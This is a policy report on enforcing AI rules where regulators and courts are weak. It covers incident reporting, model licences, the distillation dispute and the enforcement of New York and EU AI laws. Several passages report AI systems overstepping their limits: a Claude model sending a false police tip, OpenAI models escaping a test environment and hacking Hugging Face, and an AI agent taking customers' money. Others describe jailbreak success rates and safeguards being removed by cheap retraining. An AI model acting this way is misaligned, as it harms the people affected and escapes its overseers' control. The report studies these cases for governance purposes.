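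The specialist's report still led to a house-to-house recall and an international warning about the company, which had exported to at least 12 other countries that year. Neither step had to wait for a court. But a warning about one company's syrup doesn't stop another company from using the same solvent. In October 2025, more than 20 children died in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh after taking a different manufacturer's syrup.

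An AI incident could be harder to notice and investigate than the poisonings from Maiden's syrup. The children had an unusual and severe illness, and many of them went to the same hospital. Complaints from the lender's 4,000 customers would be scattered, so perhaps no single official would see the pattern. A foreign laboratory could test the syrup without Maiden's help, but an investigator might need the lender's logs to work out what its AI agent did.

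### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and reported it to their company, but nobody told TWA.

The American aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme and handed it to NASA in 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

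International aviation rules separate accident investigation from punishment. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they must be independent of the regulator. Courts can decide separately who should pay.

This system is harder to run in a country with a weak regulator. Immunity encourages pilots to report only if they would otherwise expect a penalty, so it has little effect where the regulator never suspends anyone. Pilots there may be more afraid of their employer or a politician, and the regulator's promise doesn't protect them from either. Audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, have repeatedly found that accident investigation is among the areas where countries meet the fewest standards.

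International investigations carry over better to countries with weak regulators. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopian investigators had the flight recorders read in France. International rules entitled the United States to take part because the aircraft was American. American and French investigators later objected publicly to parts of Ethiopia's final report, so the local authority's account was not the only one available. Governments also have strong reasons to cooperate on aviation, including the risk that other countries will ban their airlines.

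No treaty gives a country similar help with an AI incident. The lender's victims could not require the model's foreign developer to send engineers, and their government would have no right to take part in the developer's investigation.

Companies that use AI have less reason to report problems honestly than pilots do. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the next crash, but a lender whose AI agent takes other people's money is in no physical danger. Confidential reporting is therefore more promising for individual engineers than for companies. A university or ombud office could collect the engineers' reports, since neither can fine anyone.

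### What AI incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news coverage and volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared two of them in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and the AIAAIC Repository had 905. By October 2025, the AI Incident Database had 1,200. That growth could reflect more dangerous AI, wider use, or more attention from journalists and volunteers.

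The United States accounted for 47% of the incidents in AIAAIC and India for 2.3%. Per person, the United States had about 85 times as many recorded incidents. American companies build and use so much AI that some of this difference must be real, but the counts can't show how much.

The reports also come from a narrow group of people and newspapers. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its most-used news sources were all English-language outlets such as the Guardian and the New York Times. If the lender's customers told their story to a local radio station in Hausa or Wolof, neither database would probably record it.

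In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues proposed treating incident counts the way health agencies treat incomplete data on an epidemic. Their method corrects for late reports, media attention and how widely people use the technology. Experts then place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no evidence of the harm, through rapid growth, to a rare problem that safeguards keep under control. A regulator with few staff could use the phases to decide what to investigate first.

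Abraham and colleagues tested the statistical part on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, though California received at least one report in each of those months. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The phases the researchers assigned using each series matched in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance.

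This is strong evidence against using media counts to track short-term changes in risk, and it comes from a rich state with plenty of technology reporters. The comparison isn't perfect, since California counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover.

The case for relying on experts is weaker. Abraham and colleagues show that someone who knows the industry can pick out the important events from the database, such as the start of a new company's service, but they already knew the outcome. A fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen the official figures. A country with few AI specialists might also struggle to assemble a panel.

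Good figures on usage will be even rarer than good experts. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A regulator could do better by requiring banks to report how many transactions their AI agents carry out each month, because ten incidents in 1,000 transactions are much more worrying than ten in a million.

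### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In July one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune and The Business Times covered the case.

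Anthropic described the impact of these incidents as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The false tip seems to have done little damage, but how it came to light is worrying. The police had the message but could not tell that an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic had the records that could show this, and it took about two months to find the problem and tell the police.

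Since nobody was hurt, the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty in California's SB 53. The four-part test of whether a reporting duty can be enforced wouldn't help either, because even a clear deadline has little effect if it starts only when the company discovers the incident. A law could instead require developers to do weekly reviews of the logs of agents with internet access, and an inspector could check whether they had done so. A company with poor monitoring would then have less of an advantage over one that looks for its own mistakes.

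One case can't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic published this one, and a less open company might have said nothing. Police in a large American city can also get a developer's attention and national press coverage, which police in a small Kenyan town probably could not.

### Reports that don't depend on the company

Where enforcement is weak, the most useful reports are likely to come from people who see the harm and have no reason to hide it, such as staff at hospitals, banks, consumer groups and legal aid clinics. Hospitals and banks qualify only if they aren't using the faulty AI themselves. In The Gambia, investigators regularly contacted hospitals to ask about new cases instead of waiting for forms. A regulator with six staff could similarly call 30 clinics and consumer groups every month and ask them the same questions. Because the same organisations would answer every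 time, a sudden rise in their reports would be better evidence that harm had increased than a rise in newspaper stories.

People can't report an AI incident if they don't know that AI was involved. A bright-line rule could require every automated withdrawal or loan rejection to carry a notice that it was automated, with a reference number for the company's logs. Any customer could see whether the notice was there. The rule would do nothing about fraudsters who use open-weight models, since they would leave the notice out.

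Journalists can report incidents without an official's permission or a company's cooperation, and a captured regulator can't easily suppress a published story. But journalists cover what is new and dramatic, and in many jurisdictions with weak enforcement a powerful company can sue them or have them arrested. Their stories can therefore reveal that a problem exists, but they are a poor measure of its extent.

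Employees can report problems that outsiders can't see. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 large American corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the securities regulator had. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower protection and a system for reporting AI harms. They expect existing regulators to be able to act on many of the reports, which is reasonable in California but less so in countries where regulators rarely act.

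A law against retaliation also depends on the courts. An engineer in Lagos who is fired for reporting an incident may need years to win her job back, so anonymity protects her better than a right to sue. But a company with only three AI engineers may easily guess which of them sent an anonymous report.

A foreign authority can sometimes offer a whistleblower more than a domestic one. Dinesh Thakur, who worked for the Indian drug company Ranbaxy, reported its falsified test data to American regulators. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48 million of that under an American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government, and he did not have to convince an Indian court. But the American authorities had jurisdiction because Ranbaxy sold its medicines in the United States, and few whistleblowers receive such a large reward.

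An international body with no jurisdiction over a company can still act if its warnings carry enough weight. The World Health Organization could not fine Maiden Pharmaceuticals, but it could tell every health ministry which syrups to look for. AI has no equivalent body with access to laboratories and an established procedure for issuing alerts. If governments created one, it should accept reports directly from hospitals, employees and consumer groups, because a government could otherwise withhold them to protect a national company.

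Such a body would be most useful when the same model harms people in several countries and each country has seen only a few cases. It would help the lender's customers less if the fault lay in how one local company had set up its agent. Foreign officials would have little reason to investigate, and someone in the country would still have to get the logs.

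## Intellectual property: what happens to licences, terms of use and copied models

Developers use intellectual property and contract law mainly to protect their income, but some safety measures depend on the same laws. For example, anyone may download Meta's Llama models if they agree to avoid a list of prohibited uses. When a model stays on the developer's servers, the terms of service usually forbid misuse, such as writing malware, and often forbid customers to train competing models on its answers.

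Trade secret law protects valuable information as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can therefore show its model's weights (the trained parameters) and unpublished test results to an auditor or regulator who promises confidentiality, and can sue if the information leaks. Without that protection, the developer has good reason to show auditors and regulators as little as possible.

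These are private rights, so usually nobody enforces them unless the developer does. The developer has little reason to go to court over money that other people, such as the lender's 4,000 customers, have lost.

### From model to application

Many models have no use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Nearly 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted what users could do with the model.

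*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models referred to a use policy. Another 19.2% were Alibaba's Qwen models, whose documentation and licences don't mention the usage policy Alibaba has published for them.

Where restrictions exist, they tend to disappear when programmers build the model into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets, picked about 9,000 popular models, and searched GitHub for Python programs that used them. They counted only programs whose code loaded a model, which left 136,375 projects, and compared the projects' licences with those of the models.

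The two licences conflicted in 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In nearly all of these conflicts, a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, had replaced a restrictive one. Licences written for AI models, many of which ban harmful uses, accounted for 85% of the conflicts.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up, traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every item in the chain had a recognisable licence, AI licences were kept in only 4.2% of the moves from model to application. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 dropped those restrictions.

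In the 2025 study, the survival rate of AI licences was 0.4%. The rate was higher in the follow-up, but that doesn't show that programmers became more careful, because the follow-up covers only models whose developers declare their training data, which are about 7% of the models on Hugging Face.

### What a licence label can prove

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility rules instead of their own. They argue that the Commission's rules don't account for AI licences, which is a reasonable defence.

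A more basic difficulty is that AI licences commonly let programmers put their own code under any licence, provided they pass on the model's terms with the model. A program that loads a model by name usually downloads it from Hugging Face at run time rather than containing a copy, and whoever runs the program can read the model's licence there. Giving such a program a permissive licence may therefore break no rule.

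Programmers also neglect much easier obligations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models under permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. The text was missing from 95.8% of the models. Even when a model had both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. This suggests that use restrictions disappear mostly because programmers are careless about paperwork, not because they want to misuse models.

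If an application's label is missing, people who reuse the application may never learn of the restrictions on its model, and a restriction can only influence people who know about it. But a missing label is very poor evidence of misuse. A program without the licence may only sort recipes, while a police force may keep every licence file and use the model for forbidden surveillance. McDuff and colleagues point out that software that scans code can find a restricted model but may not reveal how anyone uses it.

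The tracing studies also cover only public code, and the lender would be unlikely to publish the program that took its customers' money. Measuring misuse would require taking a random sample of companies that use a restricted model and finding out what each one does with it. That requires the power to inspect them, which a developer rarely has.

### Enforcing the terms in American courts

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI companies' terms of use would be hard to enforce even in the United States. Copyright makes it illegal to copy a program without permission, and an open-source licence gives that permission only on certain conditions. If nobody owns a copyright in the thing being copied, people can copy it without permission, so they don't have to accept the conditions.

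Henderson and Lemley think most AI models lack copyright protection. The weights are numbers that a training process computes, and courts may regard them as purely functional. The model's answers have no human author.

The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a chatbot's answers online and a competitor trains on them, the competitor hasn't agreed to the developer's terms. American courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that federal copyright law allows. Even if the developer proved a breach, it would struggle to show how much money it had lost.

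The main American hacking law is little help either. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate that law just by breaking the owner's rules for using it.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though there were obvious cases to bring. People were using open image models to make fake sexual images of real people, which the licences forbade. San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, sued the operators of websites that did this.

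Developers may also fear that winning a lawsuit over their terms of use would set a strong precedent that websites could use against them. Many developers train models on text from websites whose terms forbid it.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes ban harmful uses, because legislation is subject to a political process and public oversight. They concede that a court might uphold a narrow, specific clause against misuse, and that a licence can prohibit some things the American constitution prevents governments from banning, such as hate speech. They are much less sympathetic to clauses that forbid competition.

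Their legal argument is untested and mostly about American law. Other countries may decide differently, and in 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image. But the case for statutes seems even stronger where courts are weak. A central bank can enforce a statute against the lender without waiting for a foreign developer to act. It still has to find the breach and resist pressure to ignore it.

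Some statutes rely on licences anyway. California's AI Transparency Act makes developers require their licensees to preserve the feature that marks content as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. With an open-weight model, the licensee could keep running its copy after losing the licence.

### Showing secrets to auditors

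Trade secret law offers stronger protection when the developer has never published the weights. It allows reverse engineering, so it probably doesn't protect what people can learn by questioning a public chatbot. But it can cover the weights, internal test results and security plans, some of which auditors need to see.

Suppose a model's weights are worth $1 billion to its developer, and there is a 0.5% chance that an auditor's employee will leak them. Letting the auditor hold a copy then has an expected cost of $5 million. Few auditors could pay $1 billion in damages, so the developer relies mainly on courts to stop competitors from using the weights, and on the threat of prison to deter the employee. If the local courts provide neither protection, the developer has a plausible reason to refuse to give the auditor a copy.

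Drug companies face a similar problem when they give regulators their trial data. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires governments to protect such data against unfair commercial use, but the protection covers only medicines and agricultural chemicals. The EU AI Act requires authorities to keep companies' secrets, but the same rule would not reassure companies in a country whose officials sell information.

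A regulator can avoid much of the problem by never holding the model's weights. Its staff can run their tests on the developer's computers and leave with only the results. This requires less trust in the regulator and the courts, though the staff have to check that the developer has given them the right model.

Companies can also use trade secret claims to delay inspections. The lender could call its agent's logs a trade secret and ask a slow court to decide whether an inspector may read them. A law could require companies to hand over records immediately and let them dispute only whether the records are published.

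### The distillation dispute

American developers' largest dispute over copying is with Chinese companies that they accuse of distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

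Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses and other account data, sometimes with confirmation from other firms. Outsiders cannot verify much of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. In June it accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

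The US government supported the accusations in September. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. It also lists a model that OpenAI had released with open weights under a permissive licence.

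China's government rejects the accusations. In July its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and thinks Anthropic wants to hold China back.

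The American position also looks inconsistent. On 1 September the Justice Department told a New York court that training AI models on copyrighted writing is fair use, as IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports. Eight days later, the security agencies condemned distillation. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that Washington can't consistently hold both positions. Henderson and Lemley had already accused developers of hypocrisy on this point.

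The criticism is fair when developers object to anyone learning from their models' answers, but weaker when they object to fake accounts. After authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, a judge accepted the training as fair use but not how the company had obtained and stored the books, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as Jewitt and colleagues note. Similarly, training on Claude's answers could be lawful even if obtaining them through fraudulent accounts was not. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, also doubts that distillation infringes copyright, which leaves contract as the main ground for a lawsuit.

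A company could copy a model without using fake accounts by buying other people's saved conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. The buyer would have no contract with the developer to break.

The American side has responded mostly by closing accounts, sharing intelligence and threatening sanctions, and much less by suing. A suit would take years, could reveal how developers detect copying, and might end in a judgment that Chinese courts wouldn't enforce.

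In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) argues that Congress should pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and that the government should put the accused companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. In *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) thinks the government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

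By late November the defences seemed to be having some effect. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work, so it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Z.ai, another of the six companies, missed its November target for a new model, partly for the same reason. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have also needed an American licence to sell Chinese AI companies more than a set amount of computing power.

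These reports rely on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, technical obstacles can slow copying without a court ruling, but copiers then turn to whichever developer has the weakest defences. The Chinese company ByteDance barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 without any of this pressure, and accepted slower progress, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026).

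### What safeguards a copy loses

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By contrast, a copy of the weights includes the refusals that the developer trained into them, but these are cheap to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of extra training removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT.

A company that distils a model gets only what is in the answers it collects. If it collects a million examples of good code, its own model learns to write code but not when to refuse. If the original model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the new model can't learn how from its answers. Coding skill is still dangerous by itself, because it helps with hacking.

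Both kinds of copy lose the safeguards outside the model. The original developer can't look for suspicious use, close an account or keep logs for investigators. If the lender ran a distilled copy, the original developer probably wouldn't know.

There is some evidence that models from the accused companies are easier to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This doesn't show that distillation was the cause, since a company can neglect safety training however it builds its model.

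Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further. The right comparison is with what the companies using distillation could have built without it, which nobody outside those companies knows. An article in Just Security argues that the government should act anyway, to keep American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

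### Unapproved cotton seed in India

India had earlier seen a technology copied and used before officials had approved it. In 2001 the authorities discovered that farmers in Gujarat had planted thousands of hectares with Navbharat 151, a cotton hybrid from a local seed company. It contained a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes cotton poisonous to bollworms. Monsanto had developed the trait, and its Indian partner Mahyco was still waiting for the national biosafety regulator to approve its own Bt seed.

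Monsanto had no Indian patent on the gene, so its main protection against competitors was the biosafety rule that kept their Bt seed off the market. The regulator ordered the state to destroy the unapproved crop. But farmers had already sold much of the cotton, and state officials did not want to burn the fields of angry voters. In March 2002 the regulator approved three of Mahyco's hybrids. Unapproved seed, which the political scientist Ronald Herring called "stealth seeds", stayed on sale for years because it was cheaper.

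Like a copied model, the unapproved seed came without some of the original's safeguards. Approved seed was sold with a packet of ordinary cotton seed to plant around the field, to slow the spread of resistance among the insects. Pink bollworms in Gujarat had become resistant by about 2010. Many farmers who bought approved seed didn't plant the ordinary seed either, so the resistance can't be blamed entirely on the illegal trade.

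Farmers had good reason to want the technology. Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim estimated in 2012 that Bt cotton had raised yields by 24% per acre and profits by 50%. Bt cotton is much easier to police than AI, since a field is hard to hide and a cheap test can detect the Bt protein. An open-weight model fits on a disk, and its copies work as well as the original.

The cotton case suggests that making one rule protect both the public and a company's market is risky. Farmers who thought the approved seed was overpriced could save money by evading the biosafety rule. Similarly, if a model's terms ban both competition and misuse, a company that wants to compete has a reason to ignore the terms entirely.

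### The case for weaker protection

Weak intellectual property protection can do a lot of good. Until 2005 India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves, so its companies could copy foreign drugs. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's HIV treatment to aid groups for $350, when the brand-name drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. The World Health Organization began checking the quality of such medicines that year, regardless of who owned the patents, so copies could be cheap and still be checked.

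Cheap AI models could similarly help a clinic or school that can't afford an American developer's prices, and local programmers can adapt an open-weight model to languages the developer ignored. Copying also prevents a few companies from controlling a technology many people depend on, which is one of Henderson and Lemley's main reasons for not wanting all the terms enforced.

Open-weight models also benefit safety researchers, who can examine the weights, try to remove the safeguards and publish what they find without asking the developer. Restrictive terms can discourage this work. The terms for Llama 3.2 forbade users from circumventing its safety measures and made no exception for research. Henderson and Lemley say that AI companies have threatened researchers who published results the companies didn't like.

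Where enforcement is weak, such terms may deter researchers more than criminals. A university in Nairobi that tests a model's safeguards has a reputation to protect and is much easier to find than a fraudster in the same city, who probably hasn't read the terms.

This argument is strong for models that can do only moderate harm. It is much weaker for a model that could help somebody make a nerve agent, because one bad user could do more damage than all the good users could offset. But even for that model, a licence that most applications drop is a poor defence, and not releasing the weights would be safer.

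Governments can protect researchers without making all terms of use unenforceable. A statute could forbid developers to sue anyone who tests a model in good faith. To make the rule simple for a weak court to apply, the statute could cover anyone who registered the test with a university or regulator beforehand, so a judge would only have to check the date.

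## How AI and data rules have been enforced so far

Replacing licence terms with statutes helps only if public bodies enforce the statutes, and few AI laws have been in effect long enough to show how often they do. New York City and the European Union have both struggled to enforce their AI and data rules, even though they have more money and expertise than most governments.

### New York City's hiring law

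Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using software to score job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which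 explanation is correct.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. If the auditors were right, the agency had noticed at most 6% of the problems at the companies it reviewed.

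The agency also received only two complaints in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints, and it routed three correctly. Better call handling might not help much, though, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them.

Larger fines wouldn't fix this either, because the law fails earlier, when violations have to be detected and reported. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation, but each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of unaudited use could already cost an employer over $500,000. Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations.

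New York City has a similar problem with its own AI. A state audit in September 2026 found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that total doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

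### The European Union's missing authorities

The EU AI Act gave the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority, one to police AI systems on the market and one to approve the outside bodies that assess them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the deadline, 13 states hadn't announced their choices and 21 hadn't submitted a national law to implement the Act.

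The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, published its latest full count on 17 June 2026. Nine states had named both kinds of authority, 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither. The nine include Finland, Italy and Slovenia, whose laws took effect after the deadline, so at most six states met it in full.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum) also found eight that summer, three of them provisional. Denmark is hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute counts it as complete because a 2025 law named its authorities, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported in August that it still had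 no national supervisor. Perhaps the 2025 law doesn't cover the rules on chatbots and deepfakes that had just come into force.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes between government bodies over who gets which powers, slow legislatures, and political events such as Germany's early election. Austria's Green party, which was in opposition and had reason to put this harshly, similarly complained that the government had wasted a year arguing over responsibilities (Grüne, 2026). These causes don't include a lack of money or engineers, so a richer government won't necessarily set up an AI regulator faster.

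Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to restrict general-purpose models' access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when it gained this power, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

An early test of the EU AI Act came in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. By late November the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged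 EU leaders to ensure that these requests lead to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also called for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, which the EU now largely has to take on trust.

### AI offices that haven't opened

Governments with less money have had similar delays. Chowdhury and Das (2026) report in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023 that promised a Responsible AI Office. The cabinet didn't approve the strategy until February 2026, and the office still didn't exist that April. Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023, but its own Responsible AI Office hadn't opened three years later.

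Rwanda expected its policy to cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%, as of 2023. But 2023 was the policy's first year, and the government may have raised much more since. The $76.5 million also covers the whole policy, and an office with a small staff would cost far less.

Bangladesh's new policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das expect its data authority to start with about a dozen officials borrowed from another government division, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. Chowdhury and Das would prefer one well-funded regulator that focuses on two or three sectors. They also want governments to train civil servants before deploying AI and to make their own databases work together.

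Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council, which still didn't exist in April 2026. But in January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its communications ministry could do this under its existing powers over websites.

### Worldcoin, Meta and Grok

Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia have also acted against large foreign technology companies without an AI law:

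| Case | Legal basis | Speed | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldcoin in Kenya | Public safety for the suspension; the Data Protection Act of 2019 for the court order | Suspended nine days after launch; judgment 21 months later | Suspension, then an order to delete the data | The company stopped scanning |
| Meta in Nigeria | Competition and data protection law | Penalty after an investigation of 38 months; appeal decided nine months later | $220 million and changes to its data practices | A tribunal upheld the penalty |
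| Grok in Indonesia | A 2020 regulation on online services | About two weeks after the abuse became widespread | Temporary block | Access restored after three weeks, on conditions |
| Grok in Malaysia | The Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998 | Eight days after the first notice | Temporary block | Access restored after 12 days |

Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human and not an AI. In Kenya it gave each person it scanned about $50 in cryptocurrency. In May 2023 the country's data commissioner told the company to stop collecting data, but it carried on and launched publicly on 24 July. The interior ministry suspended Worldcoin on 2 August, after about 350,000 Kenyans had signed up.

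In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and that the consent it obtained by offering them cryptocurrency was invalid. The court gave the company seven days to delete the data under the data protection commissioner's supervision. Deletion is difficult to verify because a hidden copy could be on any server.

Fining Worldcoin would have achieved little, because Kenya's data protection law caps fines at 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. Worldcoin would therefore have paid at most about 11 cents per person who signed up, far less than the $50 it was already willing to give each of them.

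The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates over constitutional rights, brought the court case. Forus' *The Illusion of Governance* (2026) argues that civil society groups often do the work of absent regulators, citing groups in eastern Congo that help displaced people challenge errors in aid registration. Kenya did have a regulator, but its order hadn't stopped the company.

Nigeria's competition regulator began investigating Meta in 2021, after WhatsApp changed its privacy policy. It concluded that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and had given them fewer choices than Europeans. In July 2024 it fined Meta $220 million, and a specialised tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Nigeria's data protection commission had separately fined Meta $32.8 million. Meta told a court that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but it settled the data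 commission's case in October 2025 and kept both services in the country.

The Meta case is the best evidence here that a fine can work in a country with weak courts, though it took four years. Several things made it easier than a typical AI case. Much of the evidence was in Meta's own published policies, which officials could compare with its European ones. A tribunal heard the appeal, so the case avoided the queue in the ordinary courts. Meta also had tens of millions of Nigerian users to lose, whereas an AI developer with few customers in Nigeria could have ignored the penalty.

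The Grok cases began when users of Musk's social network X used the chatbot to make sexualised images from photographs of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January 2026 and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Within days, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

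The blocks may deserve only part of the credit, since Britain and California also opened investigations that week and India had already demanded changes. People could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. In early February, Reuters journalists could still get Grok to make sexualised images of people who they said had not consented.

### Blocking compared with fining

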